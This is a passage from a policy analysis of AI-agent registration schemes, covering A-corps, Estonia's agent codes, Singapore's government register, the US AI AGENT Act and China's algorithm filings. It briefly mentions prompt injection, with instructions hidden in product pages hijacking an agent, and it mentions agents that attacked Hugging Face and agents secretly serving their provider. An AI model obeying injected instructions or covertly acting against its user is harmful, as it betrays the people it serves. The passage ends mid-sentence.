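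The incentives might also attract the wrong operators. A cap on liability is worth far more to an operator whose agent could empty its customers' savings accounts than to one whose agent can at worst spoil a few hotel bookings. TRUSTe's privacy seals seem to have attracted dubious websites for a similar reason. Fraudsters, however, would gain nothing from a cap, because they plan to disappear before anyone sues.

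Requiring a bond discourages risky operators, because an insurer will charge them more or turn them away. But in Werbach's scheme the legal protections begin with standard registration, the middle tier, and only full registration requires a bond. A risky operator could choose standard registration and get the protections without an insurer ever examining it. It would be safer to grant limited liability only to operators that post a bond or carry insurance, although fewer would then register.

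Operators can also get limited liability without a new register by running an agent through an ordinary limited liability company (LLC). Arbel and colleagues point out that many US states let people form an LLC without naming its owners. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, recall Nay's 2023 argument that the laws of several states do not clearly prevent an AI from running a company with no human in charge. Anyone who wants the protection without the disclosure will probably choose an LLC, unless a voluntary register offers something better or the states stop allowing this use of LLCs.

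### Shells with few assets

Suppose an A-corp with $500 in its account causes $2 million of damage. The registry identifies the company and its owner, but the victim still gets only $500, and the owner can start another A-corp the next day.

Hadfield and colleagues raise a version of this objection, warning that owners could offload liability onto an agent that has legal personhood. They also doubt that personhood is needed, since tort law, property law and existing companies already provide ways to hold someone responsible for what an agent does. Desai and Riedl (2026) are even more sceptical of applying rules made for human agents to software. They argue that ordinary software design already deals with several of the problems, arguably better than the law disciplines a human agent. In a client-server system, for instance, the agent can only send requests, and the service's own computer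 can refuse them.

Arbel and colleagues reply that an owner with limited liability can still lose their stake in the company. Courts can also hold the owner personally liable ("pierce the veil") if the owner gave the company too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide a fraud. An owner who ordered the wrongdoing, or who negligently created a harmful system, is liable in any case. Arbel and colleagues see no deterrent value in making owners pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented. They want courts to be stricter with A-corps than with other companies, and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

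That is a reasonable answer for reckless owners, but it does less for victims of accidents that were nobody's fault. A company without money also weakens the case for thick identity, because an AI has little reason to protect a company that has nothing to lose. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has asked what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to lock up. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, a post in soniafpearson's personal newsletter, discusses this objection. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Arbel and colleagues reply to Harari that registration gives the law assets it can reach. That is true only if the company has assets, and they don't propose a minimum.

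Veil piercing is also less dependable than it sounds. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 case that Arbel and colleagues cite, a taxi had run down a pedestrian. The company that owned it had two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required, $10,000 per cab, and its shareholder owned shares in ten such companies. New York's highest court held that the company's lack of money was not enough reason to make him pay personally. Arbel and colleagues doubt that owners would split up A-corps in this way, since each one costs money to register and fund, and note that AT&T has not formed millions of subsidiaries. But the taxi business was split up this way, and software can handle the paperwork for a thousand companies much more cheaply.

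Two governments have proposed companies run by AI, with different rules on capital. Argentina's government sent a bill to Congress on 29 May 2026 that would make an "automated company" pay for harm out of its own assets. The bill was still under consideration in late August. Arbel and colleagues criticise it for omitting the registry, keys and ownership disclosure that a victim would need to find the right company.

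Delaware's proposal, published on 13 July 2026, would create an "artificial intelligence company" with a single owner, who would lose the owner's protection by failing to keep the company adequately funded or by using it for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The company would have to keep a log of its activities and tell everyone it deals with that it is part of a test. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice would decide which companies to admit, and officials could suspend them. The companies could not engage in banking, and the programme would end after 30 months.

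This is closer to licensing than to registration, and it would be hard to run for millions of agents. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez give no figure for adequate capital either. In the taxi case, the New York court held that if the required insurance was too low, the legislature had to raise it. Lawmakers who grant agents limited liability would also have to set the required amount, and the right amount for an agent that books flights would be far too low for one that trades securities.

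## Estonia's agent code and Singapore's register of government agents

Estonia's government wants to register AI agents without giving them legal standing, whereas some scholars would turn them into companies. A person would register a code for software that acts on her behalf, and the code would link everything the software did to her. Singapore's government is also building a register, but only for the agents its own staff use.

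### From "AI ID codes" to a bill

Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved the Estonian plan in June 2026. According to The News International's *How Estonia plans to control AI agents through digital identities* (2026), people and organisations often had to give an AI assistant complete access to their accounts and files, and "AI ID codes" would let them grant limited powers instead. Euronews' *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026) said the codes would help companies as well as individuals. Aldane (2026), in *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities*, gave another purpose, tracking the decisions that AI systems make. Limiting powers and tracking decisions call for different records, because a service needs a record of what an agent may do in order to limit it, while tracking requires somebody to keep logs wherever the agent acts.

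Some of the coverage went much further. Bloomberg announced legal rights for bots in a headline, and a former Estonian minister wrote about an official non-human member of society. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, replied in *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) that the plan involved neither new rights nor legal personhood, though he was giving his personal view of a public discussion.

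The economy ministry described its plan in a statement on 24 September, published in full in *Ministeerium* (Tähismaa, 2026). Registration would be voluntary and open to Estonian citizens, people with a residence permit or right of residence, and e-residents, who are foreigners with an Estonian digital identity. One person could have several agents for different purposes.

The ministry then allowed only 12 days for consultation on its draft law. Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) reports that by 19 October practitioners, state agencies and lawyers had criticised it, while the other ministries had not commented. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which relays a report by the public broadcaster ERR, adds that no ministry had approved the draft by the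 deadline. Only the State Chancellery had endorsed it.

A missing approval is weaker than a rejection, and some ministries may have run out of time. But the first trials depend on the tax authority and the health insurance fund, which are outside the economy ministry, so the government needed explicit support from its other ministries.

By late October the government had also narrowed the plan. The original version let individuals and companies register agents, and let each person have several. Under the new version, only individuals can register agents at first, one each, and the government will assess how the system works before going further.

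*Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November to amend the Public Information Act, which covers access to public information and sets general rules for state databases. The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, must pass the bill before the code for AI agents can be created. Supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt, according to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026).

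### What the code would record

The plan builds on a system Estonians already use every day. Every resident has an eleven-digit personal code, and state registries, banks, pharmacies and schools file their records under it. The code isn't secret, and Ilves notes that it appears on invoices and class lists and that knowing someone's code is useless by itself. To act as that person, you would also need their ID card or phone and their PINs.

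Estonians also delegate tasks to each other through these codes. An accountant files a company's taxes under her own identity, using rights that the company has granted her. The delegation record lists who granted the authority, who received it, what it covers and when it ends. Ilves counts at least 191 separate permissions that he can grant for tax and customs reporting alone.

If the company uses an agent instead of the accountant, the tax portal receives only the login of the person who set the agent to work. That login doesn't show that software is acting, what the person allowed it to do or when its authority ends. An agent code would give the software its own entry in the delegation record.

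In the design Ilves described in August, an agent code has the same format as a personal code but comes from a separate series, probably starting with 9. The first digit of a personal code shows the holder's sex and century of birth, and no living person's code starts with 9, so a service could recognise an agent code by its first digit. Many existing databases could presumably store agent codes with little change, but software that works out a birth date from the code would need an exception for them.

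A separate register would link each agent code to its owner. Daily Baltic describes authorities using the register to check whom an agent is acting for, and the September statement says service providers could do so too. Neither source describes a register that anyone could browse.

The code would belong to the owner's software in general and stay the same when she switches models. Ilves compares it to a digital twin of the person, to which she can connect one agent or many. In Arbel and colleagues' terms, this is "thin" identity. The code leads to a responsible person, but a bank could not tell from the code alone which model it was dealing with, or whether that model had caused trouble for other customers.

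An Estonian bank would learn immediately whose agent had contacted it, so Estonia's approach to privacy is almost the reverse of the pseudonymous registry that Hadfield and colleagues propose. Banks and public bodies in Estonia already use the same number to identify each person, so a second number linked to the first would do little to help them combine their records. In a country without such a number, the same design would be a much bigger change. As with the IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed, services that compared complaints could see when they concerned the same code.

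### What a service would do on receiving a code

Liina Vahtras, the minister of economy and industry, gives the example of a person who lets her agent pay invoices of up to €100 but confirms larger ones herself. The agent would present its code to her bank, which would look up the owner and apply the limit. The bank could add its own conditions, such as a lower limit or human confirmation for certain transactions, and service providers could refuse agents altogether.

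A limit on each invoice would not protect her for long. A hijacked agent could pay fifty fake invoices of €99 and empty her account of €4,950 without exceeding the limit. The bank would also need to limit the daily or monthly total.

The ministry has planned three trials, and a spending limit helps only in the payment trial. In another, an agent would summarise ten years of a person's blood tests from the health insurance fund's data. If the agent passes those results to the wrong party, the owner can revoke its access but can't get the results back. The safeguard would have to limit what the agent can read and where it can send the data, but the second limit is hard for the fund to enforce once the data has left its systems.

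The third trial involves two tax returns, one for value added tax and one for the income and social taxes that employers withhold and pay. Businesses file most of these returns, so the trial is poorly suited to a scheme that only individuals can join. A company director who is already authorised to file the returns could perhaps pass that right to her own agent, but the company would have no agent in the register, and the arrangement would end if she left.

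The limit of one agent per person could be mild or severe, depending on how the code works. Ilves cites Taavi Kotka, who was the government's chief information officer before him, as saying that a person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a day and needs one separate identity to entrust to all of them. If the code works like that, the limit hardly restricts anyone. But all of a person's agents would then share a code, and a service might be unable to tell the agent that pays her bills from the one that reads her blood tests. Separate codes, which the September plan allowed, would have made it easier to give each agent only the access it needs.

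### Vahtras's case for the code

Vahtras argues that the state needs to step in because people already let agents analyse their emails, review their bank balances and buy flights, and some hand over their credit card details to do it. She told ERR that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but would not give agents identities of their own.

The ministry had made this point less clear in September by describing the code, in simplified terms, as the digital identity of a person's agent. The two descriptions are compatible, because the same statement said that an agent would not be a separate person and would have no rights. The code would identify software as a particular person's agent.

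Owners would benefit directly from using the code, whereas users gain little directly from showing an ID under the identifier schemes of Chan and colleagues. An Estonian who registers an agent could stop giving it unrestricted use of her own login, which would benefit her even if she doesn't care whether strangers can trace her.

But because registration is voluntary, a bank can't treat the absence of an agent code as evidence that a human is present. A request with a code comes from an agent, or at least from someone using an agent's code, but a request without one could come from a person or from an agent working in a browser where that person has already logged in. The bank would still need other ways to detect undeclared agents, or a confirmation step that software can't complete alone.

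The code would do little at first in Vahtras's flight example, because a foreign airline has no reason to consult an Estonian register. The government wants to raise recognition of the codes at EU level after the trials. The traveller's Estonian bank could help sooner by refusing a payment that exceeds her limit, but only if the payment arrives with the agent code attached. If the agent typed in her ordinary card number, the bank would have no sign that software had made the purchase.

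### Cybernetica's objections

The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, the company called the draft incomplete, contradictory and inadequately prepared, warned that adopting it in that form could be dangerous, and recommended that the ministries not approve it.

Arne Ansper, a development manager at the company, told ERR that registering an agent would not make it secure. The agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, comparable to those people have with an ID card or the phone-based Mobile-ID and Smart-ID. An agent with weaker protection and broad authority from its owner could lower overall security.

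This objection follows from the way Estonian identity already works. A personal code can be public because nobody accepts it as proof of identity. An agent code would end up in the logs of every service the agent visited, and if services accepted the code alone as proof, anyone who copied it could pose as the agent. So the agent needs a secret key to prove that the code is its own.

It is harder to protect a secret key than to give one to software. A person using an ID card types in a PIN, which a thief with the card doesn't know. An agent that pays invoices overnight has nobody to type a PIN, so its key must be available to software at all times. Malware on the owner's laptop might steal the key, as might someone who broke into the company hosting the agent. Even a perfectly protected key is no defence against a prompt injection, because the hijacked agent would use its genuine key to carry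 out the attacker's instructions.

An agent also could not sign a tax return in its own name, because EU law defines the signatory of an electronic signature as a natural person. The owner could sign at the end, which is safer but means that the agent has only prepared the return. If the software signed for her instead, this would require a legal rule on when she is bound by a signature she never saw.

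Ansper's warning about overall security concerns the weakest way into an account. Registering an agent adds a way in. If a customer has allowed her agent to do nearly everything, a thief who can steal the agent's key no longer needs to defeat her Smart-ID.

How much this matters depends on what people would do without the code. Someone who already lets an agent work inside her logged-in bank session lets it do almost everything she can do there, so a separate credential with a €100 limit would be safer even if its key were poorly protected. Someone who would never have used an agent, but signs up because the state seems to vouch for it, takes on a new risk. So does anyone who grants broad permissions because choosing among 191 narrow ones is tedious. Cybernetica's objection is therefore strongest against a code with broad default permissions and weakest against one that allows very little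 until the owner adds permissions.

Vahtras's answer that the code creates no identity for the agent addresses the fear of artificial persons but not the security problem. Under the September plan, the Information System Authority would build the means to register agents and check on whose behalf they act. The ministry did not explain how an agent would prove that a code was its own. Allowing only one agent per person limits the number of weak credentials but doesn't strengthen them. The government could reduce the risk by starting with agents that only prepare payments and tax returns for the owner to approve with her own PIN, and letting them act alone once their credentials are good enough. The health trial would still need protection from the start, because an agent can do harm just by reading the data.

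### Singapore's register for 150,000 officers

Singapore's planned register covers the agents used by the government's 150,000 public officers. Marketing-Interactive's *Singapore to create registry for AI agents*, which draws on a report in The Straits Times, describes it as a safeguard that would track the agents' owners and activities. The register is part of "AI assistant desk", a set of tools that the Government Technology Agency (GovTech) is developing so that officers can use AI securely for coding, writing reports and scheduling meetings. At the time of that report, selected officers were testing the tools, and GovTech planned a wider rollout later in 2026.

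Besides the register, GovTech is developing restrictions on agent actions such as deleting files or emailing people outside the government, and automated checks for inappropriate prompts and outputs. These are meant to work even when an officer uses a tool from an outside company. An investigator could use the register to find out whose agent had tried to delete a folder, but the restrictions might prevent the deletion.

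Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, also covers agent identity. It recommends that an agent have its own identity, tied to a person, department or supervising agent that can account for it. Under the framework, organisations should prevent users from authorising an agent to do anything the users may not do themselves, and should record the delegation. The framework acknowledges that current identity systems, built around individual people, work poorly for agents that serve several users or create sub-agents. A register with one named owner per agent would have the same problem when a team shares an agent.

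Guidance on agentic AI from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency includes a "trusted agent registry". An organisation could use such a list to stop its agents from taking requests from unknown agents. But a listed agent may have been hijacked, so the organisation would also have to check each request.

### Registering staff and registering the public

An employer can make registration a condition of using its systems and block agents that aren't on the list, which a government can't easily do to the public. It already knows who its staff are, so it doesn't need to establish who operates an agent. When an officer resigns, the personnel department can have her agents removed the same day. Estonia's register would show that an owner had died, since the state records deaths, but it wouldn't show that an owner had stopped using an agent two years ago and left its key on an old laptop.

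Singapore's agents work for the government, which also keeps the register and runs many of the systems they enter, so it can change a permission and the system that enforces it at the same time. In Estonia, the owner chooses the software, the state keeps the register, and a private bank decides whether to accept the agent. Each can do its part properly and the result may still be unsafe, for example if the bank checks the code but the owner has installed an agent that leaks its key.

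Monitoring is also easier to justify for government staff than for private citizens. A government should be able to reconstruct what its officers' agents did with citizens' data, and officers can expect their employer to log work on its systems. A central log of everything private citizens' agents did would show the state what those citizens bought, whom they paid and which medical records they consulted. The core of the Estonian register is a link between an owner and a code, which reveals far less, provided that the details of each action stay with the bank or clinic.

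Singapore's register would have its own gaps. If an officer pasted government documents into an agent on her own phone, the register would not record it. The register is also designed for internal use, so a resident who receives a message from an agent claiming to represent a government office couldn't use it to check the claim unless GovTech opened it to queries. The restriction on emailing outside recipients should keep genuine messages rare at first, but it won't stop fraudsters from sending fake ones.

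## The US AI AGENT Act and its federal register of agent providers

The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require the largest online platforms to admit the agents their users choose. The companies providing those agents would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. Singapore's government can require registration because it owns the systems that its officers' agents enter, but the US bill would apply a similar requirement to systems the government doesn't own.

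### From discussion draft to S. 5051

On 29 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), for comment. He introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The text seems to have changed little in between. The draft and the introduced version, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), both have 25 pages and cite the same federal statutes. Warner's office used the same five points to summarise the draft in *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026) and the introduced bill in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also describes the introduced bill, including the registration, the certification and the penalties for each user, in terms that fit the draft.

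Warner presented the bill on the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. He cited the attack as an argument for the bill, but he had written the draft before anyone knew about it. The bill grew out of his ACCESS Act of 2019, which would let people appoint an outside service to manage their social media accounts. This is why the AI AGENT Act's official purpose is to promote competition and make it cheaper for consumers to switch services. That purpose does not include tracing harmful agents.

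Warner introduced S. 5051 as its only sponsor, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day. It was pending there in the summer of 2026 and does not appear to have moved since. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so someone will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. Warner did this with the ACCESS Act, which he reintroduced in May 2025 as *To promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs* (2025) with Republican Josh Hawley and fellow Democrat Richard Blumenthal. The AI AGENT Act has less visible support. Warner's office published endorsements for three other bills in his July package of AI bills, but none for this one.

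### What platforms must offer and what providers owe

Warner's draft defines a large online platform as a product, app or service with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. Users of such a platform would have the right to appoint one or more "custodial user agents" to shop, post and change account settings for them. The platform would have to maintain an interface for these agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. If the platform's own agent used a better interface, competitors' agents would be entitled to an equivalent one.

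The largest shops, social networks and banks would presumably qualify. An airline probably wouldn't, because none carries 50 million people in a month, though one might if everyone with a frequent-flyer account counted as a customer. The bill could therefore leave United's ban on booking agents in place.

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers University law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) traces the idea to older rules about networks. She compares it with a 1968 decision that made the US telephone monopoly let customers attach their own equipment to its lines. Under the draft, an Amazon customer could similarly send her own agent to shop there. If she used Amazon's Alexa instead, Alexa would have to serve her interests and not Amazon's.

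Platforms could still limit the burden by setting thresholds for how often an agent may call on them and charging for anything above, as long as the fee is proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of giving access. In its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks the price of a product thousands of times an hour. A provider that finds a fee unreasonable could ask the FTC to review it.

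In exchange for access, the agent owes its user duties much like those of a lawyer or a trustee. It must protect her data and use it only for the job she gave it, never for advertising or profiling. It must not profit at her expense, cause her foreseeable harm, or go against her directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records that she can ask to see. It may hand her authority to another company's agent only with her express permission, and that agent then owes her the same duties. No contract or consent form can waive these requirements.

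Davis Wright Tremaine expects providers to respond to these duties by moving from behavioural advertising towards subscriptions and flat fees. Warner's office would also allow advertising that doesn't rely on tracking, and possibly commissions from sellers, provided the agent doesn't put them ahead of the user's interests.

Warner's draft places the duties on the agent itself, which can't pay a fine. The provider must take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply, and is responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations. If an agent with sensible safeguards books one far too expensive hotel room, it is unclear whether anyone other than the software has broken the law. The bill also has no rule on who bears the loss.

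### The provider registers, even if it is one person

The Act would require agent providers to register, although Warner's office calls the register a list of "trusted, secure AI agents". One entry for OpenAI would cover all its consumer agents, so a marketplace looking up an agent would learn which company provides it but not which of that company's millions of users sent it.

The draft does not require providers to link each agent to the identity of its human operator, although CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reported that it would. It does require the FTC to make rules that let a platform verify that a request comes on behalf of a user. The platform would normally know who the user is anyway, because the agent is using her account. Anyone else who wanted to find her would have to go through the platform or the provider.

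The draft defines "provider" more broadly than usual, as anyone who operates or offers a custodial user agent, including "a user who operates a custodial user agent on the user's own behalf". Someone who installs free software on a laptop and uses it to buy groceries from a large platform would first have to register with a federal agency.

Warner's office does not explain why the definition includes people who run their own agents. A plausible reason is that the right to appoint an agent extends only to agents from registered providers. If the definition left these people out, they would have no right of access and would have to use a company's product. A short online registration form might be as light a burden as the free, automatic IDs that Chan and colleagues suggested.

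However, the duties fit her badly because she is both provider and user. She would owe loyalty to herself, keep records for her own inspection, and take reasonable measures to stop her agent from failing her. The draft doesn't distinguish duties that protect the user from duties that protect other people, such as meeting the platform's security conditions. It would make more sense to exempt her only from the duties that protect the user.

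The bill also requires registration only for providers whose agents use the platforms' special interface. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not deal with agents that control the user's own browser and appear to the platform as the user. Such an agent does not need the interface, so its provider does not need to register. The duties of loyalty may not apply to the agent either, because the bill defines a custodial user agent as one that acts in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner", and an agent that passes for a person is not transparent. A platform could still ban such agents under its own terms, if it could detect them.

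### A start-up's route through the register

Suppose a start-up has built an agent that restocks household goods, and wants it to buy from an online marketplace with 80 million US customers.

The start-up first registers with the FTC. The draft allows the FTC to set uniform terms and let providers register by self-attestation, meaning the start-up itself declares that it meets the terms. The FTC may set special terms for sensitive fields. For example, an agent that moves money between bank accounts might get a narrower scope than one that buys detergent.

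The FTC or a certification body it recognises must evaluate the registration within 180 days of the filing. The draft does not specify what an evaluation involves, or what happens if the provider fails it or the evaluator misses the deadline.

On the most natural reading of the draft, the agent can start shopping before the evaluation is done. The provider must register before its agents use the interface, but the draft does not require it to wait for the evaluation. A platform may turn away an agent whose provider "fails to register", but this start-up has registered. Its agent could therefore handle customers' accounts for up to six months before anybody outside the company has examined it.

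Warner's office seems to want a stricter process. It describes "pre-vetting" by certification bodies and says that registration would guard against malicious apps posing as helpful software. Its example is "This Is Your Digital Life", the personality quiz that gathered Facebook users' data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But the maker of such a quiz could sign a self-attestation as easily as anyone else, and six months is enough time to copy people's data. The FTC could address this by treating a registration as complete only after the evaluation.

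That would hurt many start-ups, which can't wait half a year for their first customer. A compromise would be to admit new providers immediately but restrict their agents, for example by allowing only small purchases and blocking access to private messages, and then loosen the restrictions after the evaluation. The FTC could probably do this under its authority to set the scope of an agent's access.

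The start-up can strengthen its position by getting a certificate from a certification body, which must publish standards at least as strict as the duties in the Act and periodically reassess the agents it certifies. A certificate in good standing creates a rebuttable presumption that the provider complies. If the FTC later accuses the start-up of misusing data, the FTC has to produce evidence that outweighs the certificate.

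The quality of the certifiers is therefore important, but the draft's test of their independence is weak. No single provider or platform may own or control a certifier, or supply most of its revenue. A certifier that earned a tenth of its income from each of ten providers would pass, even though it would lose money every time it refused a certificate.

Now suppose the marketplace refuses the agent because it stores customers' login details carelessly. The marketplace must already have filed its privacy and security standards with the FTC, which publishes them. It has to send its reasons to the start-up and report them to the FTC, which publishes the report without personal or commercially sensitive details. The start-up then has 14 days to fix the problem, though the June draft left that number in brackets as still open. The marketplace may keep the agent out until the start-up shows it has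 fixed the problem.

The start-up can also appeal to the FTC, which may order the marketplace to admit the agent if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the marketplace submitted. This standard favours the marketplace, which only needs a defensible reason. The draft also sets no deadline for the FTC's decision, so the start-up may run out of money during a year-long appeal that a large company could wait out.

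These protections apply only when the platform relies on its security standards. A platform may also exclude an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", and in that case the draft requires no report and gives no right to cure or appeal. A marketplace that wanted to keep out a competitor would have a reason to call the problem fraud. The start-up could complain to the FTC, but that remedy is slower and less certain.

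Finally, the FTC can remove the start-up from the register. The section on deregistration requires only that the provider operate one agent that has violated the duties. Elsewhere, the draft attributes violations to the provider only if they form a pattern, and Warner's office writes of "repeat violations". The difference would matter most to a company with many products, because deregistration applies to the provider, so a violation by its shopping agent could also shut out its banking agent.

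A deregistered provider loses its right of access to every large platform. It may still operate elsewhere, and CyberScoop notes that the FTC could not forbid a platform from continuing to deal with it. The draft also has no rule to stop the provider's founders from registering a new company the following week. The FTC would have to write one and, to enforce it, record who controls each provider.

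### What a violation could cost

The draft treats a breach of the Act like a breach of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC set the current maximum penalty for that, $53,088 per violation, in January 2025. The figure normally rises every year, but there was no cost-of-living adjustment for 2026, according to a Federal Maritime Commission notice that kept the Commission's own penalties at the 2025 level (Federal Register, 2026).

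The draft also tells the FTC to count each affected user as a separate violation. If the start-up has 20,000 users and sells all their shopping histories to an advertiser, the maximum is

20,000 × $53,088 = $1,061,760,000.

A court would be very unlikely to order a small company to pay a billion dollars. Under the existing statute, the FTC must show that the company knew or should have known its conduct was prohibited, and the court must consider the company's culpability, its ability to pay and whether the penalty would put it out of business. The threat of such a penalty would probably affect settlement talks more than judgments.

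Penalties for platforms are calculated the same way. A marketplace that unlawfully shut out agents belonging to 200,000 customers could face up to $10.6 billion in penalties. The maximum for the woman running her own agent is $53,088, because she is the only user affected.

### The standards the bill depends on

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have 180 days from enactment to identify open protocols for connecting agents to services such as messaging, shopping and personal finance, or to write model standards where none exist. Its mandate includes "verifiable delegation", which has four parts: limited-scope permissions that the user can revoke, a way to verify an agent's identity and registration, immediate notice when a user revokes a permission, and auditable records of what the agent did.

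With all of this in place, the marketplace could automatically check that each order came from the start-up's agent, that the start-up was still on the register, and that the customer had allowed purchases of this kind and not changed her mind. Web Bot Auth already does part of the first check by tying a request to the provider's web domain. The rest is less mature. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that NIST could draw on work at the IETF and the engineers' association IEEE, but much of the IETF's work on agents is still in draft, and six months is a short time to finish it.

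The open protocol provisions in Warner's draft also need revision. They define an open protocol as one that governs how large platforms exchange data with each other. If a court read that definition literally, it would exclude a protocol between a start-up's agent and a platform. The draft also does not require platforms to adopt the protocols NIST chooses. Unless the FTC required them to by regulation, each platform could design its own interface, and the start-up would have to build and maintain a connection to each one.

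### Auditing whether an agent is loyal

Goodman doubts that anyone can yet supervise agents as the draft requires. Investigators would need reliable records of what an agent did and why, to tell whether it had gone wrong or was secretly working for the platform. She argues that an agent's own account of its reasoning is not reliable enough, and that when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to the one responsible. Users' interests are also hard to specify. A shopper may care about price, quality, ethics and status at once, and an agent that misjudges these priorities can look much like one that favours its provider.

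She doesn't think this is fatal to the bill. Laws can force technical progress if capable institutions back them, and Congress could support work on auditing methods and standards.

The objection applies much more to some duties than to others. The draft requires records of an agent's actions, not their reasons, and an ordinary log of orders, messages and payments would meet that requirement. Loyalty is harder to check, but an auditor may not need to read the agent's reasoning. She could give the agent thousands of identical shopping lists, vary only whether a seller pays the provider a commission, and compare what it buys. This would reveal a systematic bias, but not whether the agent was disloyal to a customer in a particular case.

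A simpler weakness is that the duty to keep records makes an exception when users tell their agents to delete them. This protects the privacy of honest customers, but it also lets someone who uses an agent for fraud have the evidence destroyed. For the register to help with tracing, the FTC would need to require providers to keep a minimal record for a fixed period, even if the user asks for deletion.

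### The FTC's capacity and independence

The bill would give the FTC a lot of work. The agency would have to write the rules, evaluate every registration within 180 days, recognise and supervise certifiers, hear appeals from providers and assess compliance regularly. Because a person running her own agent counts as a provider, registrations could reach the hundreds of thousands if such software became popular. Certification bodies could take over many of the evaluations, but hobbyists are unlikely to pay for certification, and the FTC would still have to supervise the certifiers.

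The FTC has a year to issue its regulations, but the Act takes effect after that year even if they aren't finished. Platforms might then have to admit registered agents before the FTC has decided what registration requires.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to dismiss commissioners of independent agencies. Goodman expects the ruling to make the FTC more politicised, and she singles out the registration requirement as a provision that may rely too heavily on the agency's independence. An administration could delay an unfriendly company's evaluation or threaten to deregister the company, which would cut it off from every large platform.

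Outside certifiers would offer only limited protection, because the FTC decides which of them to recognise and can rebut the presumption a certificate creates. Near-automatic registration would protect companies better, since an official who only accepts completed forms has little chance to favour some companies over others. But it would let in providers that nobody has vetted. If Congress distrusts the FTC, it would do better to keep registration easy and write precise grounds for deregistration into the Act, with a deadline for decisions and quick access to the courts.

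### Whether mandated access makes platforms less secure

A platform that must open an interface to outside software gives attackers another way in. Davis Wright Tremaine lists the size of this risk among the questions the bill leaves open, and the attack on Hugging Face made that question more pressing. An agent allowed to do whatever its user can do can also change the user's delivery address or account settings. If a seller hides instructions in a product page and the agent follows them, the platform will see a valid request from a registered provider.

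Warner's office argues that a way to validate trustworthy agents makes users and platforms safer, and the argument has some merit. As with Estonia's agent code, separate access with limited permissions is safer than a shared login, but it creates new risks for customers who would not otherwise have used an agent and for platforms that currently keep agents out.

Platforms could reduce this risk by requiring users to confirm sensitive changes personally, and the draft allows platforms to set security conditions where reasonably necessary. But platforms would also be tempted to overstate the danger. Goodman notes that the European Union has had trouble enforcing similar access rules against Apple and Meta. The FTC would have to decide which security conditions are genuine, and it would often depend on the platform for the evidence.

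## China's algorithm filings and its planned platform for registering agents

China already has compulsory AI filings, whereas the US bill would build a federal register from scratch. Companies have had to file certain algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, since 2022, and public generative AI services since 2023. Neither system was meant for agents. In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies proposed that officials explore a platform for registering agents. By late July a separate standards project had issued the first 2,000 or so agent identity codes, which are voluntary so far.

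### The algorithm registry

The registry began with rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. They apply to software that selects or ranks what people see, such as news feeds, and to systems that assign work, such as those that send orders to food-delivery riders. A company must file if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which roughly means it can spread views or move people to act together. In January 2023, further rules extended this duty to software that generates or alters text, images, audio or video.

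The company files within ten working days after launch, so it doesn't need permission to launch. It gives its name, the type of algorithm and the field of use, and attaches its own assessment of the algorithm's risks. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, studied the registry in 2022 and reported that filings also covered training data and the use of biometric information.

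Most of the information companies file stays with the regulator. The public list shows the company, algorithm, product and filing number, along with a general explanation of how a recommendation algorithm works. A delivery rider might learn from the explanation that the system considers distance and estimated time, but not how much weight it gives to each.

The CAC has 30 working days to check the documents. If they are complete, it issues a filing number, which the company must display. The fine for refusing to file is only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), but the CAC can also order a platform to stop updating its content, which would hurt a news app far more. The first public list, in August 2022, had 30 algorithms. By 2025 the lists included thousands.

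### Filing a generative AI service

The rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and use the same public-opinion test, which in practice covers almost any chatbot. A company that uses generative AI only internally is exempt.

This filing comes before launch and is much more demanding. The company applies to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews the application and passes it to the national office. The application includes a security assessment, the user agreement, the company's rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A technical document from February 2024, which later became a national standard, lists 31 risks and sets minimum scores:

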